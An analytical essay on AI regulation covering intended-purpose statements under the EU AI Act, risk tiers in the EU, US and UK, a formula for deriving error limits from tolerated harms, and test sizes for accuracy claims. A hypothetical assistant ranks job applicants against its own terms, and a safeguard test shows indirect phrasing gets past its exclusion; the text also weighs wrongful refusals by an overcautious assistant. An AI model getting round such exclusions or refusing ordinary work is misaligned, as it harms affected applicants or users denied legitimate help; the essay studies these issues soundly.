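A hypothetical AI assistant reads a company's emails and documents and answers requests about them. It will rank job applicants if asked. Its terms of service forbid "high-risk uses under the AI Act", but its website has a page for personnel departments, with a video of it picking five candidates out of fifty. The provider tries three statements of intended purpose, and changes its other materials to match the second and third.

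| | Vague | Over-broad | Usable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose statement | "Helps your team get more done." | "Analyses any document and advises on any business decision." | "Summarises emails, meeting notes and reports of up to 30 pages in English, French or German, for office staff who can open the originals. It does not assess, rank or compare people, advise on court cases or voting, or control equipment." |
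| Terms of service | Forbid high-risk uses in one general sentence | Allow every lawful use | Repeat the specific exclusions |
| Marketing | Shows the assistant choosing candidates | Shows the assistant choosing candidates | Shows only summaries, and the video is gone |
| Actual capability | Ranks applicants on request | Ranks applicants on request, with unknown accuracy | Declines most requests to rank applicants |
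| Likely status under the draft | High-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk, if the safeguard is good enough |
| What a tester can measure | Nothing in particular | Too many things to finish | Errors in summaries, and failures to decline |

The vague statement fails because the materials contradict each other. The terms forbid something that the video advertises and the product does. Under paragraph 12, the general exclusion would not help. A tester could not use the statement either, because "get more done" does not specify any output that could be wrong.

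The over-broad statement is more honest, because the terms, the marketing and the product are now consistent. But the provider must now show appropriate accuracy for ranking applicants, judging loan requests and every other high-risk decision a business might make, and it could never test them all.

With the usable statement, a tester can collect emails, notes and reports in the three languages, and count the summaries that get a name, date or decision wrong. The page limit matters because a good result on two-page memos is weak evidence of how the model will do on 30-page reports. Staff can open the originals, which is part of the context of use and affects how much harm an error is likely to do. The provider still has to choose an error limit, but it now knows which use and which errors the limit applies to.

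The exclusions in the statement need to be specific, because most office workers don't know what "high-risk" means in EU law. They also have to match the Act's list. Most of the list covers cases in which a system judges a person, which is how abeldantas summarises it, but it also covers critical infrastructure, elections and help for judges. A statement that excluded only judgements about people would therefore leave gaps. A real provider would check its wording against every entry.

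DLA Piper reads the draft as not covering tools that merely organise CV data. Summarising a CV goes further because a summary has to omit information, and an applicant can miss out on an interview if it omits a qualification. The provider could argue that summarising CVs is only preparatory, but it would be safer to exclude job applications from the intended purpose.

The exclusion then needs its own test. Suppose testers send the assistant 200 requests to compare people. Half are plain, such as "rank these applicants", and half are indirect, such as "which of these five profiles best fits the team?" The assistant declines 98 of the plain requests and 40 of the indirect ones. These separate results are more informative than the overall rate of 69%, because they show that the safeguard would stop nearly everyone who asked openly but fewer than half of those who asked indirectly, whether or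 not they meant to get around the rule.

No figure in the draft shows whether this is sufficient. A provider could probably raise the second result by making the assistant more cautious, but the assistant might then refuse to summarise a meeting about who should lead a project. The testers should therefore count wrongful refusals too.

### Exclusions that nobody enforces

Even a well-written exclusion can fail after release. A provider that runs its assistant on its own computers may be able to see some of what customers do, but it has little commercial reason to look. If a large customer's personnel department uses the assistant every day, enforcing the exclusion could mean losing the contract. The general principles in the draft require clear and consistent limits but do not require anyone to check whether customers respect them. To find out whether a provider enforces an exclusion, an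 authority could start by asking how many accounts it has warned or suspended for breaking it.

Many users will also never read the statement. When they open a chatbot, they see an empty box that accepts any question, which suggests a much wider range of uses than the documentation describes. EPD points to growing evidence that people use chatbots in connection with elections and that chatbots can influence their opinions. These users may not know that they are outside the intended purpose.

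If the provider's exclusion was good enough, the Act treats such uses as misuse, and the provider of an ordinary system has no Article 15 duty to make the answers accurate. This is a gap in the intended-purpose approach, since bad advice is just as bad for the person who gets it when the provider did not intend to give it. Stronger safeguards can narrow the gap by making the excluded use harder, and a model floor could cover some of what remains.

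However, the Act can make a business user responsible as a provider if the user deliberately puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe asked the Commission to specify when this happens. Without a clear rule, the original provider can say that the user changed the system's purpose, while the user can say that it only used the system's ordinary functions.

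### The case for allowing exclusions

A provider can't list every permitted use. This is the main argument against responding to these failures by ignoring exclusions and requiring every general assistant to be accurate at whatever people can make it do. DIHK observes that uses evolve and that nobody can define them in advance for every hypothetical situation. If the law allowed only listed uses, the product would no longer be general. Treating every assistant as high-risk would make people who only wanted meeting summaries pay for tests of how well it ranks job applicants.

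Exclusions avoid both problems, and a provider needs only a limited number of them. The Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only through a formal procedure. A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk category therefore has to exclude only the listed uses and can leave the rest open.

BSA adds that providers may have little control over or knowledge of what happens downstream. That is a fair reason not to blame them for every misuse, but a poor reason to accept a disclaimer alone, because a provider can always control its own advertisements and usually has some control over how its assistant responds. abeldantas notes that developers already train chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, and concludes that they could block high-risk uses too.

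This is harder than he makes it sound. A request for bomb-making instructions is usually recognisable from its content, but a request to compare five people may look like ordinary office work, and whether it is high-risk can depend on what the user does with the answer. No safeguard will catch every such request, so it would be reasonable to accept some misuse and require providers to block obvious requests for excluded uses, test how often less obvious ones get through, and stop advertising those uses.

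## Sorting uses by the harm of an error and setting an error limit for each

A purpose statement identifies which errors a tester should count, but it doesn't set a limit on them. The provider of the office assistant still has to decide how often a summary may get a date wrong, and a hospital has to decide the same about drug doses. Setting these limits separately for every product would be slow, and makers of nearly identical products would probably choose different ones. Sorting uses into tiers avoids both problems, because all the uses in a tier face the same requirements.

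The EU and the US federal government sort AI uses by the harm an error could cause, and the UK's data protection authority does so more loosely. None of them gives a number for acceptable error, so a regulator or developer has to work one out.

### Three ways of sorting uses

The EU has two routes into its high-risk tier. According to the European Commission, the first applies to a system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law covers and an outside body must assess. The EU's July 2026 amendment moved this route closer to a test of harm by no longer counting a component that only adds convenience or efficiency as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

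The other route is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system whose declared purpose matches an entry falls in the tier unless the Article 6(3) exception for minor tasks applies. A provider that relies on the exception must record its reasoning before release, show it to an authority on request and register the system in an EU database. The amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Systems in the tier must reach the "appropriate" accuracy required by Article 15 and meet other requirements, such as risk management and human oversight.

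The US government sorts its uses of AI by what an agency does with the output. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to federal agencies in April 2025, calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on civil rights, health and safety, critical infrastructure, sensitive government assets, or access to things like jobs and credit.

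OMB presumes that fifteen categories of use are high-impact, although an agency official can rebut the presumption in writing. One category is translation when the response is legally binding or the conversation directly informs an agency decision. The same translation model would therefore be high-impact in an asylum interview, but probably not when an analyst uses it to skim a foreign newspaper.

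For high-impact uses, the agency must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and provide human oversight, appeals and a way to give feedback. An agency that can't inspect the model may test it by sending queries and observing the outputs, which is often the only option with a commercial general-purpose model. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the AI. Small pilots are exempt, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

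Whether a use counts as high-impact depends a lot on the words "principal basis". Scott Kupor, director of the US Office of Personnel Management, applied them to recruitment in an August 2026 memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Kupor (2026) reads the test to mean that résumé screening is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the application and uses it to justify the decision. Under the EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, human review alone does not take a recruitment tool out of the high-risk tier.

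Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, criticises this reading in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). He points out that a tool can greatly affect an outcome and still not count as high-impact. This seems right. If a summary omits one of an applicant's qualifications, an official who reads the summary first may view the whole application less favourably.

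Kupor asks agencies to check the accuracy of résumé screening by sampling, with particular attention to results that would remove an applicant. That is a sensible priority, since a wrongly rejected applicant has more to lose than an official who reads one unsuitable application. But he leaves agencies to decide how accurate the screening must be.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) uses a sliding scale instead of tiers. It enforces data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. The ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence*, from April 2024, explains that a model's outputs don't have to be 100% accurate and that the right level depends on how people will use the model. A model used to make decisions about people, such as one that sorts customer queries by priority, needs high accuracy, while one used for inspiration needs less.

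The ICO's *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, published that December, largely kept this position after a consultation. Respondents generally accepted that accuracy depends on purpose, but disagreed about how much is necessary and whether the developer or the deployer is responsible. The ICO replied that clear communication between the two should keep accuracy proportionate to the final use. It wants developers to explain how accurate a model is and what it is for, and suggests labels and confidence scores. One law firm warned that developers might put less effort into accuracy if a disclaimer were enough, which is a real danger in a scheme that sets no minimum.

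The law firm Cripps objected that uses of generative AI don't divide easily into information and inspiration. For example, somebody who asks a chatbot for ideas for a speech about a colleague may repeat an invented fact in the speech. Many respondents wanted worked examples, which the ICO promised to consider for future guidance. An AI code of practice had apparently not yet been published when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) included an article on what to expect from it.

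| | EU, Annex III | US, OMB memorandum | UK, ICO position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sorts the use | The provider, before sale | The agency that uses the AI | Developers and deployers, case by case |
| What brings stricter requirements | A declared purpose on the list | Output that is a principal basis for a significant decision | Decisions about people, or users who rely on the output as fact |
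| What follows | Appropriate accuracy, which the provider must declare, and other duties | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, oversight and appeals | Accuracy in proportion to the purpose, and clear information about it |
| Error limit | None | None | None |

For general-purpose models, the most important difference is who sorts the uses. A provider has to classify its product before it knows how carefully customers will check the results. An agency can see its own checks, so it can classify the same chatbot differently in two offices, but it also has a motive to find that its checks are good enough. The EU's list is harder to dispute, but it covers only the uses that lawmakers thought of.

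### What makes an error worse

Four criteria are enough to sort most uses: how severe the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it affects, and whether somebody will catch the error before it causes harm. Article 7 of the AI Act includes close versions of all four among the factors the Commission must consider before adding a use to Annex III.

The *EU AI Act* (2024) also defines a "serious incident", which could serve as the top category of severity. The definition covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A regulator could define the harm it wants to limit as any of these and count lesser harms, such as wasted time, separately.

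Whether an error can be reversed depends on people finding out about it. A bank can reopen a loan application that it wrongly refused, but an applicant who never learns that the software misread her salary has no reason to ask. A right of appeal therefore makes an error less harmful only if people can tell that an error was made.

The number of people affected depends on how many outputs the system produces and how far each one spreads. A wrong dose in a patient's record usually harms one patient, while a wrong figure in a benefits handbook can harm everyone who relies on the handbook.

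Whether someone will catch the error is the easiest criterion to judge too optimistically, because a plan can include a reviewer who has no time to review. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because his department no longer had the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. This may limit the damage an agent can do to a network, but such monitoring would not detect a plausible but wrong number in a document.

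### Calculating an error limit

These criteria can produce a number. The harms to expect in a year are the number of outputs, multiplied by the error rate, the share of errors that escape checking, and the chance that an escaped error does harm. To get the error limit, set the expected harms equal to the number that the regulator will tolerate and solve for the error rate:

> Error limit = tolerated harms per year ÷ (outputs per year × share of errors that escape checking × chance that an escaped error does harm)

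Suppose the clinic and the office from earlier were much larger and each produced a million summaries a year, and suppose the regulator tolerated ten harms a year in each. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Drug-dose summaries | Meeting notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tolerated harms per year | 10 | 10 |
| Summaries per year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of errors that escape checking | 20% | 2% |
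| Chance that an escaped error does harm | 5% | 0.1% |
| **Error limit** | **0.1%** | **50%** |
| Expected harms per year if 1% of summaries are wrong | 100 | 0.2 |

The error limit for dose summaries is 10 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.05), which is 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.1%. For meeting notes it is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. A model that gets 1% of summaries wrong therefore fails for dose summaries, where it would do ten times the tolerated harm, but easily passes for meeting notes, where it would do harm about once in five years.

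Errors in meeting notes do so little harm that the limit based on harm is 50%, so usefulness has to determine the target. Suppose that each set of notes saves an employee two minutes and each mistake takes twenty minutes to find and fix. The tool wastes time overall once more than 10% of its notes contain a mistake, so 10% is the highest rate worth accepting. Most buyers will want a much lower rate, and a regulator can leave that decision to them.

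If the product has its own automatic check, the tester can measure errors after that check or count the check as part of the escape share, but doing both counts the same protection twice. The tester also has to calculate expected harm separately for each kind of error, then add the results before comparing the total with the ten. An invented dose and a missing one, for example, may differ in how likely they are to escape a reader and in how dangerous they are.

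Every error limit above zero implies a number of tolerated harms. If the other figures are right, a limit of 0.1% allows ten injured patients a year, whether or not the regulator publishes that number. A regulator may be reluctant to publish it because it sounds callous, but doing so at least lets patients and doctors argue about it. OMB's requirement for a signature from the person who accepts the risk would mean more if that person had to sign next to the number.

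### When the inputs are guesses

Before release, nobody knows exactly what share of errors will escape or how often those errors will do harm. For the dose summaries, suppose the escape share is between 10% and 40% and the chance of harm is between 1% and 10%. The error limit is then 1% with the most favourable figures and 0.025% with the least favourable, a forty-fold range. The model with a 1% error rate passes only if the most favourable figures are correct.

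It would be safer for a provider to start near the strict end and relax the limit as evidence comes in, though it will be tempted to choose the lenient end. The escape share is fairly easy to measure before launch. A hospital can plant known errors in test summaries, give the summaries to doctors who don't know which ones are wrong, and count how many errors they miss. The chance of harm takes longer to measure because someone has to follow up real errors that got through.

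The inputs can also affect each other. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe an "accuracy paradox", in which pursuing accuracy can lead users to trust a system blindly and weaken the checks on it. Their argument is conceptual, but the formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the error rate of the dose summaries falls from 1% to 0.2%. Doctors then rarely find a mistake, so they check less carefully, and the escape share rises from 20% to 60%. Expected harms fall only from 100 to 60 a year, even though the model makes one-fifth as many errors. The error limit also tightens from 0.1% to about 0.03%, because the old limit assumed better checking.

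This is a reason to measure the escape share again after every large improvement in the model. On these figures, patients are still better off with the improved model, and Li and colleagues don't conclude that developers should stop improving accuracy.

Even with good inputs, an error limit is useful only if someone can show that a system meets it. The next section explains how many tests that takes.

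### The problem of volume

The formula makes the error limit stricter as a product's use grows. If the dose summariser goes from one million summaries a year to ten million, its limit falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, although nothing about the model or the patients has changed. A small competitor producing 100,000 summaries a year would be allowed errors in 1% of them. Its patients would face a hundred times the risk that the larger firm's patients face, which is hard to justify to them.

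One solution is to set the tolerated harm per million outputs instead of per year. Ten harms per million summaries gives firms of any size the same error limit of 0.1%. This treats patients equally but lets total harm grow with the market. A regulator should probably care about the total, and can limit it by setting a yearly maximum for the whole sector, dividing that by the expected number of summaries, and tightening the error limit for everyone if use grows faster than expected.

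General-purpose models make volume harder to count because one model can be inside hundreds of products. Each product maker sees only its own product's outputs, so each may stay within its limit while the same fault harms people through all the products. The harms may also happen at the same time. Hospitals can cope more easily with ten unrelated mistakes spread over a year than with ten that start the morning after a model update, even though the formula gives the same result for both.

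### Other anchors for the limit

Many developers will prefer to compare the system with something that already exists, and human performance is the most intuitive choice. This comparison assumes that somebody has measured how often people make errors, that this rate is acceptable, and that the system's errors resemble theirs. The last assumption often fails, since a model may omit less information than a doctor but invent more. The standard also depends on which people the developer chooses, as a specialist with time to spare sets a much higher one than a tired trainee. Unlike an individual doctor, a model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

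A second possible anchor is the whole system that the AI replaces, including its checks. OMB's impact assessments use a version of this, since agencies have to compare the expected benefits of AI with their existing processes. The comparison assumes that the existing process is tolerable and that the AI will do the same job. A bad existing process sets a low standard. If the agency also plans to cut the reviewers, comparing the model only with the clerks it replaces leaves out the loss of the reviewers' checks. Some uses have no existing process to compare against. If a town council has never translated its letters, almost any translation looks like an improvement, even though a wrong one could make somebody miss a deadline.

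A standard based on the state of the art, which the AI Act's recitals mention alongside intended purpose, can accept performance that isn't safe enough or require performance that isn't worth paying for. If the best model gets 1% of dose summaries wrong, a hospital that buys it meets the standard and still harms a hundred patients a year. An office that needs meeting notes could have to pay for the best model when a cheap one would do. The standard also rises whenever somebody releases a better model, so a product can fall behind it without becoming less safe.

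These anchors can conflict with a limit based on harm. Suppose clinicians who write the dose summaries themselves get 2% of them wrong and the best model gets 0.4% wrong, with the same checking and the same chance that an error causes harm. The clinicians' errors harm about 200 patients a year, and the model's would harm about 40. The model fails the 0.1% limit, but a regulator that rejects it for this reason keeps the process that harms more patients.

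In that situation, the regulator would do better to approve the model temporarily and keep 0.1% as the target. It should first check that the comparison is of harms, not just error counts, and that the reviewers will stay. The harm-based limit is still useful because it shows that 40 is an improvement but not yet a good result.

### Consequential uses outside the tiers

A more basic problem with tiers is that a great deal of harm can happen outside them. Li and colleagues collect several examples, none of which involves a use listed in Annex III. ChatGPT told a Norwegian user that he had murdered his children. It also falsely accused an American law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper report that did not exist. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight.

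Such cases support the objection that tiers enforce accuracy mainly where oversight already exists. Courts, banks, schools and border agencies have trained staff, written procedures and usually some form of appeal. A woman who asks a chatbot at home whether she qualifies for a benefit has none of these. If the answer is wrong, she may never apply, and there will be no official decision to review. The agency's software for deciding benefit claims would be in the high-risk tier, but the chatbot may not be.

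The tiers keep testing proportionate to harm. Most wrong answers to everyday questions do little harm, and testing every subject that people raise with a chatbot would cost a great deal for a small benefit per answer. Other laws also apply, whatever the tier. Data protection law covers false statements about identifiable people, and the campaign group noyb has filed complaints against developers of language models over inaccurate output. In the Air Canada case, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay compensation for wrong information from its chatbot.

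The formula can test both arguments. Suppose a chatbot answers 50 million questions a year about benefits, tax and debts, and gets 1% wrong. People asking alone are unlikely to notice an error, so 90% of the errors go uncaught, but only one in a thousand of those does serious harm. That comes to 450 serious harms a year, compared with 100 from the dose summaries at the same error rate. Per million answers, however, the chatbot causes nine serious harms, compared with 100 for the dose summaries.

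So proportionality is a good reply for an everyday use with few users but a weak one for an everyday use with millions. Other laws don't make it stronger, because compensation comes after the harm and only to people who discover the error. The woman who never applied for her benefit, for example, is unlikely to sue because she probably doesn't know about the error.

The objection also overstates how much oversight there is within the tiers. A recruiter with four hundred applications and one afternoon may check very little, and a rejected applicant may never hear why. Legislators therefore had good reason to list recruitment, even though recruiters are professionals. The list is too short, but the uses already on it belong there.

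One remedy would be to assign a use to a tier once the model receives enough questions about it. A provider that runs its own chatbot can estimate how many questions concern benefits or medicines, and a regulator could require the provider to measure and publish its error rate on any subject that exceeds a set number of questions a year. This would cost far less than full high-risk compliance.

### Uses that move between tiers

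A use can also change tier after release without any change in the software. Under Kupor's memo, an agency must treat a résumé screener as high-impact if officials start to approve its results without reviewing the applications themselves. The staff cuts that Rojas described make such a change quite likely. It will usually happen gradually, and the officials involved are badly placed to report it, because they would have to admit they had stopped doing part of their job.

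OMB's rules partly cover this. Agencies have to monitor high-impact AI for changes in the context of use, and a "significant modification" can be a change in the conditions of use as well as in the software. But the monitoring duty applies only to uses already classed as high-impact, so it doesn't cover a use that is gradually becoming high-impact. In the EU, a "substantial modification" is a change to the AI system itself. Less careful checking by a customer's staff does not obviously count, even if it doubles the number of errors that go uncaught.

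Uses can shift between categories in the ICO's scheme too. A marketing team may adopt a chatbot for slogans and, a few months later, be copying product specifications from it. Because the team never decided to move from using the model for inspiration to using it for information, nobody asked whether it was accurate enough for the new use.

A deployer can use its own records to track how often officials overrule a tool. If they overrule 8% of its recommendations in January and 0.5% in June, the tool may have improved, or the officials may have stopped checking. Planting a few known errors would show which explanation is right. If the officials miss most of them, the deployer should recalculate the error limit using the new share of errors that escape review, and move the use to the stricter tier until officials are checking properly again.

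## Choosing the accuracy measure and the number of tests

A tester who has an error limit still has to decide what counts as an error, which cases to try and how many to run. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide this work into four choices: selecting measures, balancing them against each other, measuring them on representative data, and setting the threshold for acceptance. They argue that every choice involves a judgement about which errors matter most, even if it looks purely technical. Annex IV of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to list and justify their measures, but the Act doesn't prescribe any.

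### What a melanoma detector can get wrong

Their main example is melanoma, which is so rare that a program can look very accurate by always answering "no". Suppose that 200 people in 100,000 have it, and that a working detector finds 180 of them but also flags 2% of the healthy people. (These figures are invented.)

The detector makes two kinds of error. A false negative is a melanoma it misses, and a false positive is a healthy person it flags. Recall is the share of melanomas it finds. Precision is the share of flagged people who have melanoma.

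| | Always "no melanoma" | Working detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False negatives | 200 | 20 |
| False positives | 0 | 1,996 |
| Accuracy (share of correct answers) | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% |
| Precision | None, as it flags nobody | 8.3% |

The detector's precision of 8.3% is low mostly because melanoma is rare. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have melanoma, the same detector would find 180 of 200 cases in every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag only 16 people, so its precision would be 92%. A buyer learns very little from a precision figure unless the provider also describes the patients. This is a particular problem for general-purpose models, whose providers don't know who the patients, applicants or customers will be.

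Developers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. The working detector's F1 score is 0.15. A detector with the precision and recall swapped would get the same score, even though it would miss more than nine in ten melanomas and rarely raise a false alarm.

Another way to balance the errors is to weight them. If a missed melanoma counts as much as 100 false alarms, the working detector's weighted errors total 3,996, compared with 20,000 for the program that always outputs "no". The working detector has the lower total as long as a missed melanoma counts at least about 11 times as much as a false alarm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any such weight assumes we can trade a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which some people reject.

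Reporting precision and recall separately makes the trade-off between them easier to see, but somebody then has to set a threshold for each. A detector that replaces yearly dermatologist check-ups needs higher recall than one for people who would otherwise not be checked.

### Measuring errors in free text

A mole is either a melanoma or it isn't, but the same medical record can have many acceptable summaries, so a tester can't just compare a summary with a single right answer.

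The most common measure is **claim-level factual error**. The tester splits the text into claims, checks each against the source and reports the share that are wrong. This measure misses anything the summary leaves out. It also depends on length. A summary with one wrong dose among ten claims has an error rate of 10%, and adding ten true but trivial claims halves the rate without making the patient any safer. The figure also depends on the unit counted. In the Tortus AI study, a hallucination rate of 1.47% of sentences was equivalent to about 42 hallucinations per 100 notes.

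To measure **omission**, someone lists the facts the summary should contain, preferably before seeing it, and the tester counts how many are missing. Invented facts don't affect this measure, and a model can score well by copying nearly the whole record. Experts may also disagree about what belongs on the list.

A **severity-weighted error** score gives a wrong dose more weight than a wrong appointment time. It comes closest to measuring harm, but many minor corrections can offset a serious error in the total. If a wrong dose counts as 20 and a wrong time as 1, a new version of the model could introduce a wrong dose, correct 20 appointment times and keep the same score.

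All three measures can miss a misleading summary. An accurate and complete summary may still mislead a hurried doctor if its first line reports a clear chest scan and its last line mentions a suspicious lump elsewhere. Only a test with readers would detect this.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes a good way to keep an overall score from hiding serious errors. Software that reads invoices and bank statements is usually scored by the share of characters or words it gets wrong, so a misspelt name counts about as much as a change from 1,250.00 to 12,500.00. Lonkar would set separate limits for critical errors, such as wrong amounts, missing minus signs and wrong account numbers, and good results elsewhere could not make up for exceeding one. The paper is theoretical and tests no system, but the idea is easy to apply to other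 uses. For drug-dose summaries, a regulator could set separate limits for wrong doses, missing doses and invented drugs, and combine minor errors in a weighted score.

### Why an average over uses is unsafe

The same problem arises when a provider averages over uses. If a model is right 98% of the time in nineteen uses and 38% of the time in the twentieth, its average accuracy is 95%. A product maker who depends on the twentieth use would be buying a model that is certified as 95% accurate but is wrong 62% of the time in that use.

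A regulator that wants 95% could apply the figure in several ways:

| Requirement | Result for this model | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average of the twenty uses is at least 95% | Passes, with 95% | Hides the weak use |
| The worst use is at least 95% | Fails, with 38% | Covers only the uses tested, and is sensitive to chance |
| The average weighted by number of requests is at least 95% | Passes with 97.4% if the weak use gets 1% of requests, fails with 68% if it gets half | Changes whenever customers do |

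The average weighted by requests may be the most realistic measure for a product with a stable set of customers. But for a general-purpose model, nobody knows the weights before release. Weighting by requests also gives the least protection to people involved in rare uses, even when those uses are the most dangerous.

A requirement on the worst-performing use avoids this, but it needs large samples. If all twenty uses have a true accuracy of 98% and the tester tries 100 cases in each, there is a 65% chance that at least one use will score 95% or lower through bad luck alone. A provider could also reasonably object that one odd use shouldn't block a model that is excellent at nineteen others, but it can avoid this by properly excluding the odd use from the intended purpose.

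For these reasons, it is usually best to require every tested use in a tier to meet that tier's error limit, and to test each use on enough cases for the result to be meaningful. The weighted average is still useful for estimating total harm.

### How many tests an error limit takes

If a model's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So after *n* tests without an error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below the 0.1% limit that came from tolerating ten harms in a million dose summaries, the tester needs about 3,000 tests without an error (2,995 by the exact formula).

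This is the minimum. As *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes for a similar test of object detection, a single failure raises the number required. A tester who plans for exactly 3,000 cases will also reject many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. It has a better chance if the tester runs more cases and allows a few errors:

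| Errors allowed | Tests needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 12 | 19,400 | 82% |

The table also shows how thresholds can allow for uncertainty, a question that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise. The 95% upper bound on the error rate should have to be below the limit, because otherwise a provider could pass by running a small test and being lucky. For example, two errors in 3,000 tests is a rate of 0.07%, which is below the limit, but the upper bound is 0.21%, so the true rate could be twice the limit.

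Many existing benchmarks are much too small to test a failure-rate limit like 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model responds safely to all 520, that is good evidence that its failure rate is below 1%, since 299 safe responses would be enough to show this. But the same result barely helps to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

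Developers often report error bars instead of an upper bound, but the usual formula can badly understate the uncertainty. It estimates the margin of error from the errors in the sample, so a model with no errors in 100 tests gets a margin of zero, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on its error rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results and found the usual error bars too narrow on small tests. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or simple Bayesian intervals, which standard software can calculate.

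They prefer these to the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which is wider than necessary on average. For certification, though, the exact method may be the better choice, because a one-sided Wilson bound slightly favours the provider. It would let a model pass after about 2,700 tests without an error, and a model right at the 0.1% limit has a 6.7% chance of achieving that, rather than the intended 5%.

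### Test cases that resemble the use but not each other

The calculation assumes that the test cases represent the real use and are independent of each other, and both assumptions are harder to satisfy than they sound.

A representative test of the melanoma detector needs the right mixture of ages, sexes, skin colours and cameras. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same in the test data as in the whole dataset. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that matching each characteristic separately can still leave too few people in a combined group, such as Black women. Even a test on 100,000 people contains only 200 melanomas. If ten of these are in one group and the detector finds nine, its true recall for that group could plausibly be from 60% to 98%.

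Test cases that share a source may not be independent. Several pictures of one patient are less informative than pictures of several patients, and Lonkar makes the same point about invoices from one supplier. Suppose a tester writes 3,000 questions about 300 medical records, ten for each. If the model misreads one doctor's abbreviations, it may get all ten questions on that record wrong. A standard approximation estimates the equivalent number of independent questions by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of questions per record and *r* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 questions are equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones, and a test with no errors shows only that the error rate is below 0.28%. With perfect correlation, they are equivalent to 300, and the bound is 1%.

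The correlation between errors on questions from the same record is hard to estimate when a model makes almost no errors, so the safest approach is to use the number of records as the sample size instead of the number of questions. Generating many questions from a few records is an easy way to make a sample look large, so a regulator should ask how many separate records the test used.

Asking the same question ten times doesn't help much either, because the test still covers only one question. It does show whether the model answers consistently, which is a matter of robustness.

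### Repeated attempts

A claim of 95% confidence also assumes the tester ran the test only once. A model with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% shouldn't pass, but it has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. If the developer quietly tries ten times with fresh cases, the chance that the model passes at least once is 40%. Checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as they look good causes a similar problem.

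Reusing the same cases is usually worse. If a developer corrects the instructions after each failure and reruns the test, the model will eventually pass, but the result mainly shows that the developer has fixed those particular cases.

The developer can fix this by deciding in advance how many attempts to allow and splitting the 5% risk among them. With three attempts, each would need about 4,100 clean tests instead of 3,000. The developer should also report every attempt, including the failures.

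### Official guidance on measurement

Public bodies have begun to write down such practices. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, published AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests of language models. The draft covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Comments closed on 31 March. In July NAAIMES, an international network of ten members including the EU, the UK and the US, issued *Best Practice* (2026), which still refers to the draft.

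The network's document is aimed at outside evaluators. It recommends that they calculate the number of test items from the precision they need, and use worst-case statistics instead of averages when assessing risk. It also recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the experiments before starting work on the model.

To prevent developers from tuning a model to its test, NAAIMES advises keeping a separate set of cases for the final result. It suggests, as a starting point, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With this split, a tester who needs 3,000 items for the final test would need at least 10,000 in total. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and for a strict error limit it makes more sense to fix the size of the final test first.

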